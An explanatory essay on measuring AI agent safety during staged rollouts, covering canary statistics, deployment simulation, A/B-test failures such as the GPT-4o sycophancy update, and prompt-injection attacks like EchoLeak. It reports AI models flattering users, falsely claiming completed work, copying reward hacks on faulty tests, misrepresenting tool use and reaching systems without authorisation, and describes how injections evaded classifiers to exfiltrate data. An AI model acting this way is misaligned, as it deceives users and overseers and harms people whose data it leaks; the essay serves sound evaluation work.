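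A company can also collect more user-weeks by waiting, but ten weeks with 100,000 users don't always reveal as much as one week with a million. If a harm affects only people with an unusual mailbox setup that one user in a million has, a canary of 100,000 users has a 9.5% chance of including such a person, however long it runs. Waiting helps catch accidents that could happen to anyone, but catching faults that depend on the user takes more users, preferably more varied ones.

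### Is the new version worse than the old one?

Some harms happen without the new feature. People send email to the wrong address themselves, and an older version of the agent may do it too. For harms like these, the company has to find out whether the rate has gone up, which takes far more data than detecting a single case.

The required sample depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally safe, and a common choice is 5%. Power is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, often 80%. For rare events with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

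7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance (counting differences in either direction) and 80% power. The company needs about 235,000 users in each group to detect a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 users, and 23.5 million in each to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per million.

Both tests need the same number of cases, about 24 in the old group and 47 in the new one. If the harm is a hundred times rarer, each group needs a hundred times as many users to produce those cases. A product with 10 million users can't fill even one of the groups needed for the rarer harm in a week. If its maker split all its users evenly between the versions, the comparison would take nearly five weeks, and half the users would have the riskier version throughout. An ordinary canary release has a control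 group much larger than the canary, which helps a little, but even knowing the old rate perfectly would reduce the number of canary users needed by only a third.

Large increases are easier to find. Detecting a tenfold rise, from 1 to 10 per million, takes roughly 1.1 million users per group. A small release can therefore reveal that a new version causes a rare harm far more often than the old one, but it can't show that the new version is as safe.

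These sample sizes apply only if the company checks the results once, at the end, but engineers running a rollout check every day. If they test at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced looks and stop at the first significant difference, their chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. One method of sequential testing corrects for this by using a stricter threshold at each look. With ten looks, a threshold of about 1% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

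Another method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the company check after every case. The company chooses an acceptable rate, say 1 case per million user-weeks, and an unacceptable one, say 10 per million. It then keeps a running score of how many times as likely the data are under the unacceptable rate as under the acceptable one. The score starts at 1, and each case multiplies it by 10, because a case is ten times as likely under the unacceptable rate. With 100,000 users, the unacceptable rate would produce 0.9 more cases a week on average, so each week also multiplies the score by e^−0.9, or about 0.41. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the company stops the rollout if the score reaches 16 (0.80/0.05) and continues it if the score falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95).

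Two cases in the first two weeks would stop this rollout, and two clean weeks would let it continue. The test is this quick only because the acceptable and unacceptable rates are so far apart. If the company had set the unacceptable rate at 2 per million, it would have needed 16 clean weeks. There is also up to a 20% chance that the test passes an agent with the unacceptable rate, which would harm 100 people a week at 10 million users. A false alarm delays a feature, while a missed harm continues to hurt people, so a company could reasonably make it easier to stop a rollout than to widen it.

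### Severity and exposure

Counting cases ignores how severe each one is. Suppose the inbox agent places a duplicate $10 order in one user-week in a thousand and pays a fraudulent $100,000 invoice in one in a million. The canary will show about 100 duplicate orders and probably no fraudulent invoices. Among 10 million users, the duplicate orders cost $100,000 a week and the fraudulent invoices cost $1 million. A company that ranks faults by how often they appear in the canary will fix the cheaper one first. It would do better to set a separate acceptable rate for each level of severity and to admit that the canary is too small to test the rates for the worst levels.

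Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of how rare a severe failure can be. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including tests and training runs, and found no other case as severe, so the four incidents amount to about one per 120 million transcripts.

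The rate changes greatly depending on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic had found three of the incidents in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, a rate of one in 47,000. Both figures are correct, but the second is a better guide to what happens when a model gets internet access during such tests, because the hundreds of millions of other transcripts offered little or no opportunity for this kind of failure.

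Users are a poor denominator for a similar reason. One person may ask an agent to book a single restaurant table in a week, while another leaves it running all day. Suppose harm occurs once per million agent-hours, and the canary users each run their agents for one hour a week, for a total of 100,000 agent-hours. If the agents later become always-on and work 20 hours a week for each of 10 million users, the company should expect 200 cases a week, but a calculation based on users would predict ten. Counting agent-hours also helps when the early users are the heaviest ones, as Pro subscribers may be, because a week of their use provides more evidence than a week of other people's.

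Agent-hours are an imperfect measure, since an hour spent waiting for a reply carries less risk than an hour spent paying bills. For some harms it may be better to count the actions that could cause them, such as emails sent or purchases made. Task length also matters because small risks at each step add up, as they did with Anthropic's misrouted requests. At one error per 100,000 steps, a 10-step task fails once in 10,000 attempts and a 300-step task about once in 333. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of software tasks agents can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A per-task failure rate measured on last year's short tasks will therefore tend to be too low for this year's.

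### Replaying old conversations with a new model

If a canary is too small to reveal a harm, the company can look for other evidence, such as records of how people used the previous version. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that uses old conversations to estimate, before anyone has access to a new model, how it will behave.

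OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model replace the old model's reply. Another model grades the new reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the release. A separate automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

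The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 OpenAI might have predicted 15 or 6.7. GPT-5.2 recognised almost all of the conventional tests, but it classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%). This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

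OpenAI's Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. In the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that these percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Those 13 cases, from three releases, are the ones where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the usual test produced a prediction. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

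Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simple guess that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Overall, the simulation did no better than that guess. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed substantially. The latter result is still useful because a company mostly needs warning of changes, but 11 behaviours in one release are limited evidence.

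The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and the real product, which engineers can reduce. However, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before it entered ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows entered ChatGPT during the period.

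OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each user of the inbox agent sends it 50 messages a week, a harm of one per million user-weeks occurs once in 50 million messages, which is 250 times rarer than that limit. A behaviour at the limit would occur 2,500 times a week among 10 million users. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it shows up at least once is 9.5%, the same as for the canary, because a simulation is also a sample and the same formula applies, but nobody is harmed while the company collects it.

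Recognising a new kind of failure takes more than one example. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real messages from GPT-5.4, they assumed that the audit would catch any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the smallest rate they could reliably detect was about one in 35,000. The rule of three would give one in 233,000, but it applies only if a single case is enough to recognise the failure.

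Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the harms that the company wants to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools. In a test on 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, it gave this imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes another forecast from employees' coding sessions, so the company has kept using the method for agents.

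As with shadow running, code is easier to simulate than email, because simulating an inbox agent's work would require inventing other people's replies. OpenAI's ChatGPT study also simulated only the model's next reply, so it would miss harm that builds up over several exchanges.

Above all, the method assumes that future requests will resemble recent ones. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on it when a model gains substantially new abilities. When OpenAI let dots pay for purchases, for example, it would have had few earlier conversations in which a dot paid for anything. Rates of misbehaviour also often changed more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the product may explain some of this. The steady rate assumed in the canary calculation is therefore an approximation for chatbots too.

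Forecasts based on old conversations can be much less accurate when those conversations come from a different kind of use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 that consists mostly of short conversations without tools. The forecasts were surprisingly good for ordinary chat, but for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. A company that forecasts an agent's failures from its chatbot's logs should expect a similar problem.

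### Forecasting from near misses

Another approach gets more information from each test. A model's replies vary, so a request that got a harmless answer might get a harmful one if the user repeated it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer for every request in a test set. Even when a test produces no harmful answers, these probabilities show which requests were most likely to get one.

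Jones and colleagues pay most attention to the riskiest requests, because those account for much of the danger. In their experiments, the risk *Q* of the worst request among *n* rose with *n*, and −ln *Q* shrank by roughly the same factor each time *n* grew tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing harm and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln *Q* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Reducing it by the same factor twice more gives a forecast of 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 13% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

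They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, among other things. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit in this situation, not an estimate.

The method assumes that test requests and future requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test sets from past use or from small beta tests. This gives a company another reason to run a canary, because even if no harm occurs, the canary supplies real requests whose near misses the company can measure. The company can then update the forecast at each stage of the rollout.

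In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user messages that WildChat marks as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They point out that it works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of request that turn out to be riskiest. If one user in a million has an unusual mailbox that confuses the agent, a canary of 100,000 users will probably not include that mailbox, and the other users' near misses may reveal nothing about it.

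Their solution is to train the model so that a small test better predicts how it will behave in a large release. They repeatedly split the training tasks into a small test set and a large simulated release, forecast the release results from the test results, and adjust the model to reduce the error. The training also discourages the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 for a simple agent avoiding traps on a grid. These are toy problems, but the idea suits staged rollouts because an agent whose small failures reliably predict its large ones would be safer to release gradually, even if it failed just as often.

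Other researchers deliberately make failures more common, then correct for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They then divide each harmful answer's count by how many times likelier the alteration made it. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. Fifty such answers in 500 samples would imply a true rate of one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting.

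Such an estimate gives the risk for one particular request, and small changes in wording can change that risk enormously. For one offensive question, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in 7 million attempts. For the worst of 25 innocent-looking rewordings, the estimate was about once in 700. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use in judging a product's risk unless the company also knows how users will phrase their requests.

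Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, then reverse the change and exaggerate it until the failure is common enough to count. From those counts, they extrapolate the failure rate of the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates near one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the measured value. As before, the developer has to choose the prompts, and with this method must also specify which failure to look for.

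*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead searches for the kinds of input that cause mistakes, samples those more heavily and corrects for the imbalance. It found that failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4 among models with more than 99.9% accuracy. The correction works only if the company knows how common each kind of input will be after release.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) add severity to the calculation. They start with ordinary responses, keep the most extreme, try similar prompts, and repeat. If a tenth of responses pass the first level of severity, a tenth of those pass the second, and a tenth of those pass the third, the probability of reaching the third level is one in 1,000. The severe behaviour they measured was wasteful output, such as endless repetition, but a company could define levels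 of financial loss in the same way. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use. The method is better suited to comparing two versions of a model than to predicting how many people will be harmed.

Most of this work deals with single replies, and little of it with agents that act over many steps. Angell and colleagues explain how their method could cover longer exchanges by having a second model play the user. For an inbox agent, the company would also have to simulate everyone else who might write back, and the estimate could be no more accurate than those simulations.

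## Why can an A/B test approve a harmful feature?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It praised bad ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. No attacker caused this behaviour. OpenAI had tested the update beforehand in an A/B test with a small group of users, who liked it. The test probably measured their preference correctly, so a larger sample would only have confirmed that users liked being flattered.

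### A version that users preferred

OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of honest advice) in check.

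OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared questions rather than live users, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users preferred answers from the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

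This test was a weak check on the training because it relied partly on thumbs-ups, which OpenAI had trained the model to earn.

Staff also talk to each candidate before a release, and some thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. On either account, OpenAI chose a good test result over a warning that it couldn't quantify.

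OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, after many complaints, it had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. But the restored version was also too flattering, as Altman conceded when he criticised "the last couple of" updates. An A/B test can easily miss a problem like this because it compares the new version with the old one without showing whether the old one was acceptable.

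In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's behaviour on too much focus on short-term feedback. It later promised to block releases over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised sycophancy tests, an early phase for volunteers, and announcements of even subtle changes. These changes are sensible, but the commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, a memo to OpenAI's staff set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The following June, 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

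### Which numbers must not get worse?

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had a similar problem more than a decade earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave one test group very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements looked better next to the bad results. Bing's executives measured progress by the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug was a success by their standards.

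Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so a group's total queries can change only through queries per session or sessions per user. Queries per session should fall if people find what they want faster, but the bug made them rise. Sessions per user should rise because satisfied people return, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend it as the main metric to improve.

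The same advice would have favoured HH, whose users also returned more often. People who return to a search engine probably found it helpful last time, but they may return to a flattering chatbot because they enjoy the flattery. A user may also return to an unattended inbox agent to repair what it did. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, says that OpenAI watches hourly user retention to detect faults in Codex. Retention may be a good way to notice that Codex is broken, but it doesn't show whether its code is correct. The post also argues that A/B tests have probably had little influence on models so far, since each test yields only a yes or no. User feedback can have much more influence when a company also trains on it, as OpenAI did with HH.

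A better approach is to name the harms first and then find a guardrail metric for each. The maker of an inbox agent might start with these:

| Harm | Possible guardrail metric | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email to the wrong person | Share of sent emails that the user corrects within two days | Mistakes the user never notices |
| Unwanted purchase | Share of orders that users cancel or return | Goods that are too much trouble to return |
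| Lost message | Share of deleted messages that users restore | Messages that users don't know they lost |
| Flattery | Share of deliberately bad plans that the model endorses in a fixed test | Flattery that builds up over a long conversation |

A company can enforce guardrails and still improve its product. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that designs and refines business strategies through live tests. The system's second strategy raised sales by 2.6% and had the largest gain in clicks, but it made every guardrail metric worse. By the fifth strategy, sales were up 4.8% and all the guardrail metrics had improved.

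The main drawback of watching more metrics is false alarms. If a company watches 12 independent metrics and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%. The company can instead require evidence that no metric has worsened by more than a stated tolerance. According to *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026), a company that makes every metric pass such a test does not have to tighten the threshold for each one. However, a metric with too little data will then hold up the release. *AgentX* (2026), which describes automated testing of recommendation systems, suggests a compromise in which severe deterioration in a metric blocks a change automatically and moderate warnings go to a person.

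### Why not ask the agent whether it succeeded?

An agent usually ends a task with a report, so the share of tasks reported as complete is easy to measure, but this metric can make the worse of two versions look better. For example, the old version of an agent might complete 90 tasks in 100 and report eight of its ten failures, which gives 92 reported successes. If the new version completes only 85 but reports just one of its 15 failures, it has 99 reported successes. An A/B test based on these reports would show an improvement of seven percentage points, even though the true success rate fell by five.

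False reports of success are common enough to matter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer service tasks by models from eight families. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in nearly half of the failures. For example, it might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one.

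*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, its final answer claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

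Agents sometimes do a lot of real work before making a false report. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done." Users may believe such a report for a while, which makes their ratings unreliable too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of the failures users reported involved an agent misstating what it had done. One user only later noticed that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged.

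A second AI model may not be much better at spotting these failures. Advani tried five models as judges with several sets of instructions. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the judge had the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83.

Checking the result directly is safer, for example by looking for the refund in the database. In Advani's telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the outcome, only 3% of failures came with a false claim of success. That rate is much lower than in the other domains, although telecom is only one domain and may differ from them in other ways.

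Engineers have to write a separate check for each kind of task, and for many tasks no database holds the right answer. A software check can confirm that the inbox agent replied to the supplier, but not that the user wanted the delivery that Thursday. For such tasks, the company can ask users again a few days later or pay people to audit a random sample of trajectories.

### Costs to people outside the test

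Even accurate outcome checks miss harm to bystanders, because bystanders are in neither test group. An update might make the inbox agent follow up on unanswered emails every day instead of every week. Its users would get more replies, so the update would do better in the A/B test, but the people it emailed would only get more interruptions. Similarly, an agent that checks an online shop's prices every minute may save its user money but leave the shop to pay for the traffic, which the test wouldn't measure.

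To measure these harms, the company needs metrics that cover the people and websites its agents contact. It could compare how often recipients in each test group mark an agent's messages as spam, block the sender or ask it to stop. It could also survey a sample of recipients and ask website operators about traffic from its agents.

The company's data will be incomplete. An email provider knows when its own customers report spam, but it may never hear from people who use another service. The company would also be collecting data about people who never agreed to take part. A limit on how many messages each agent may send is cruder than a good metric, but it requires no information about the recipients.

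### Competing for the same tables

Users in the two groups can also affect each other, a problem that statisticians call interference.

Suppose a town's restaurants have 100 free tables on a Friday, and far more than 100 people want one. Half of those people use an agent that checks for cancellations once an hour, and the other half use a new version that checks every minute. The new version gets 60 of the tables and the old version gets 40, so the test shows a 50% improvement. When everyone has the new version, there are still only 100 tables, so users as a group get no more tables than before.

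Interference can also hide harm. If the constant checking slows the restaurants' booking systems, bookings may fail more often in both groups. If both failure rates rise from 10% to 20%, the test will show no difference.

These effects occur on real platforms. *A/B Testing* (2023), a review of the research, cites evidence of them at LinkedIn. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes two studies at Airbnb, where a change that deters guests from booking some listings can send them to listings in the control group. In the first study, on fees, assigning whole clusters rather than single units to each version reduced the bias. In the second, on price suggestions for hosts, the researchers estimated that interference accounted for 54% of the apparent effect, but they had too little data to be sure.

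For an agent, the natural clusters are often organisations or regions. A company could give the new version to everyone at some firms and nobody at others, so that most colleagues who deal with each other have the same version. The result is less precise than if users were assigned individually, because people at the same firm tend to resemble each other. With *m* people per firm and a correlation of *r* between colleagues' outcomes, the test needs about 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many users for the same precision. At 100 people per firm and a correlation of 0.05, that is almost six times as many. The new version's effects can also spread between clusters, since people at different firms write to each other.

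Another option is a switchback test, in which a whole market alternates between the versions, perhaps every half hour. It suits a ride-hailing service better than an inbox agent, because emails the agent sends in one period get replies in the next.

A company can also try to calculate the effect on other people. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a ride-hailing platform pays drivers to work in certain zones. Total trips may rise while drivers leave neighbouring zones where riders already wait longest, so the researchers set a limit on the loss in those underserved zones. In a simulation based on 3.1 million New York trips, a rule that ignored uncertainty broke the limit in 16% of its choices in one scenario. Their method, which allows for random error and for bias in the estimates, broke it in 0.06%, but about a quarter of the time it did not recommend any change. The method also needs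 a correct account of who affects whom. This is harder to get for an inbox agent, whose maker may not know whom it will write to next week, than for a ride-hailing company with a map of neighbouring zones.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can also change how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

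In experiments with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first of two problems, where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison isn't fully randomised, because the planted cheater's neighbours were chosen at random but the agents that cheated later were not. The smaller experiments, which did control what each agent saw, also support the conclusion that seeing a neighbour cheat makes an agent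 more likely to cheat.

Agents cheated mainly after seeing another agent cheat. With no earlier work to look at, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated, and none of 155 in teams of seven did, so a large team wasn't enough to cause the problem. A small release gives agents few chances to see another agent cheat. If 1% of agents have a new version and each agent sees the work of six others at random, the chance that at least one of the six has the new version is about 6%. At 50%, the chance is 98%. The number of encounters between two agents with the new version grows with the square of the rollout's size, so a 1% release produces one ten-thousandth as many such encounters as a full release.

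A larger A/B test has the opposite problem, because agents in the control group can copy cheats from agents that have the new version. Both groups then get worse, and the difference between them shrinks. The remedy is again to assign whole teams, and to include some teams in which every agent has the new version. Vaid also recommends that developers let agents see each other's graded work during tests.

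Catching a cheat afterwards may not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. Early warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, another outcome check that the agent can't influence.

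The results may not carry over to other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so nobody knows yet whether inbox agents would copy a tactic such as falsely claiming urgency to get quick replies. A company would have to test its own model on its own kind of work.

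### After the test ends

If an agent signs its user up for a 30-day free trial, a two-week test ends before the first charge. Most online experiments are about that short, according to a survey of 13 organisations cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper summarises a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who mostly thought that harmful changes rarely look beneficial at first, or beneficial ones harmful. In 200 Netflix tests, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

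The exceptions often involve the quality of what users see. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer rules against clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A short test can also reject a good change. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), an account by members of the team, describes a test in which Facebook sent some people only a few notifications. They used Facebook less at first, but after a year they were using it more.

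A long-term holdout can reveal such reversals. The company releases the feature widely but withholds it from a random group of users for months or years, then compares that group with everyone else. Bing kept 10% of its users out of all experiments and changed the group once a year, according to Dmitriev (2016).

Holdouts cost a lot to maintain, and they deny some people a feature that may be good for them. With agents, the company would also have to keep an old version running while giving its users urgent security fixes. The product changes during the holdout, as dots did when OpenAI began routing some tasks to other models, so the result describes several versions of the agent rather than any single one. Most of the evidence on holdouts concerns how much people use a product, but people could keep using a harmful agent for years, so the holdout needs to track harms as well.

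### Hidden in the average

A change can also help most people a little and hurt a few badly. If 99.93% of users become one point happier on a 100-point scale and 0.07% become 100 points less happy, the average still rises by 0.93 points.

The 0.07% comes from a sample of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI analysed after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. That share of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some would have been ill anyway and the analysis had no comparison group.

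Heavy users deserve separate attention. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may use it more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a fuller version of the Times story, that some colleagues thought the study was too small and that the suggestion made no progress for months.

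A company can find harm that an average hides by counting the people in each group who pass a threshold of serious harm and comparing the counts. This may require software to search private conversations for signs of illness, which intrudes on users' privacy, but the test needn't be enormous. By the formula used earlier for rare events, about 34,000 users in each group would be enough to detect a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released HH, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

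## Why can deliberate abuse stay out of the telemetry?

Most of the harms so far were accidents or side effects that nobody was trying to hide, but an attacker can conceal abuse and choose when to commit it. Even if a company knows how many users it needs to catch an accident, it may therefore learn very little about abuse.

People abuse agents in two main ways. An outsider may attack users through their own agent, usually with a prompt injection, and satisfaction ratings can reveal this only if the users notice the attack. Or the user may direct the agent against somebody else. Ratings can't reveal this misuse, because the user gets what they asked for and has no reason to complain. The victim may never learn that an AI agent was involved.

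### Waiting for more users

Attackers who want money have a reason to ignore small releases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prompt injection campaign against the inbox agent costs $50,000 to develop and earns an average of $0.20 for every user it can reach. It would earn $20,000 from a canary of 100,000 users, a loss of $30,000, but $2 million from a release to 10 million users. The campaign would break even at 250,000 users.

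The attacker has a reason to wait even after paying for the attack. Suppose the company will discover and block the attack the first time anyone uses it. Using it on the canary earns $20,000, while waiting for the full release earns $2 million if the attack still works by then. Waiting earns more on average if the attack has more than a 1% chance of still working.

The rule of three therefore doesn't apply to attacks. A week without incidents puts an upper limit on the rate of accidents, but attackers may not have started yet.

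Real attackers seem to weigh costs in this way. After searching the public web for prompt injections, Google wrote that attackers "tend to engage based on cost/benefit considerations". Such attacks used to be difficult, and hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expects more attacks now that AI systems are more capable and attackers can automate their own work. If the campaign in the example cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, it would break even at 25,000 users, and the canary would be worth attacking. Cheaper attacks would therefore make canaries more informative, but they would also harm the first users.

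The argument is weaker for attackers with particular targets. A spy who wants one executive's mail needs to reach only that executive, not 250,000 users, and the executive may well be an early adopter.

An attacker can also join early and behave well for a while. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs built a tool that offered agents a random fact each day. The tool was harmless at first, but later changed its own description, which agents read. An agent connected to WhatsApp then sent the user's message history to a stranger. A company that had reviewed the tool during a canary release, before the change, would have found nothing wrong.

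### Stealing data while the assistant works normally

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned earlier, is the best-documented example of an attack that looks like ordinary work. The company Aim Security discovered it in 2025. An outsider sent the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later used that email as source material, it followed the instructions, looked up confidential information in the victim's files, and put it into a web request that the outsider could read.

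According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections and its filter for removing suspicious links. It then sent the data out through a Microsoft domain that the product's security policy already allowed. Copilot routinely reads documents and contacts Microsoft's servers, so neither action would look unusual on a chart of errors or delays.

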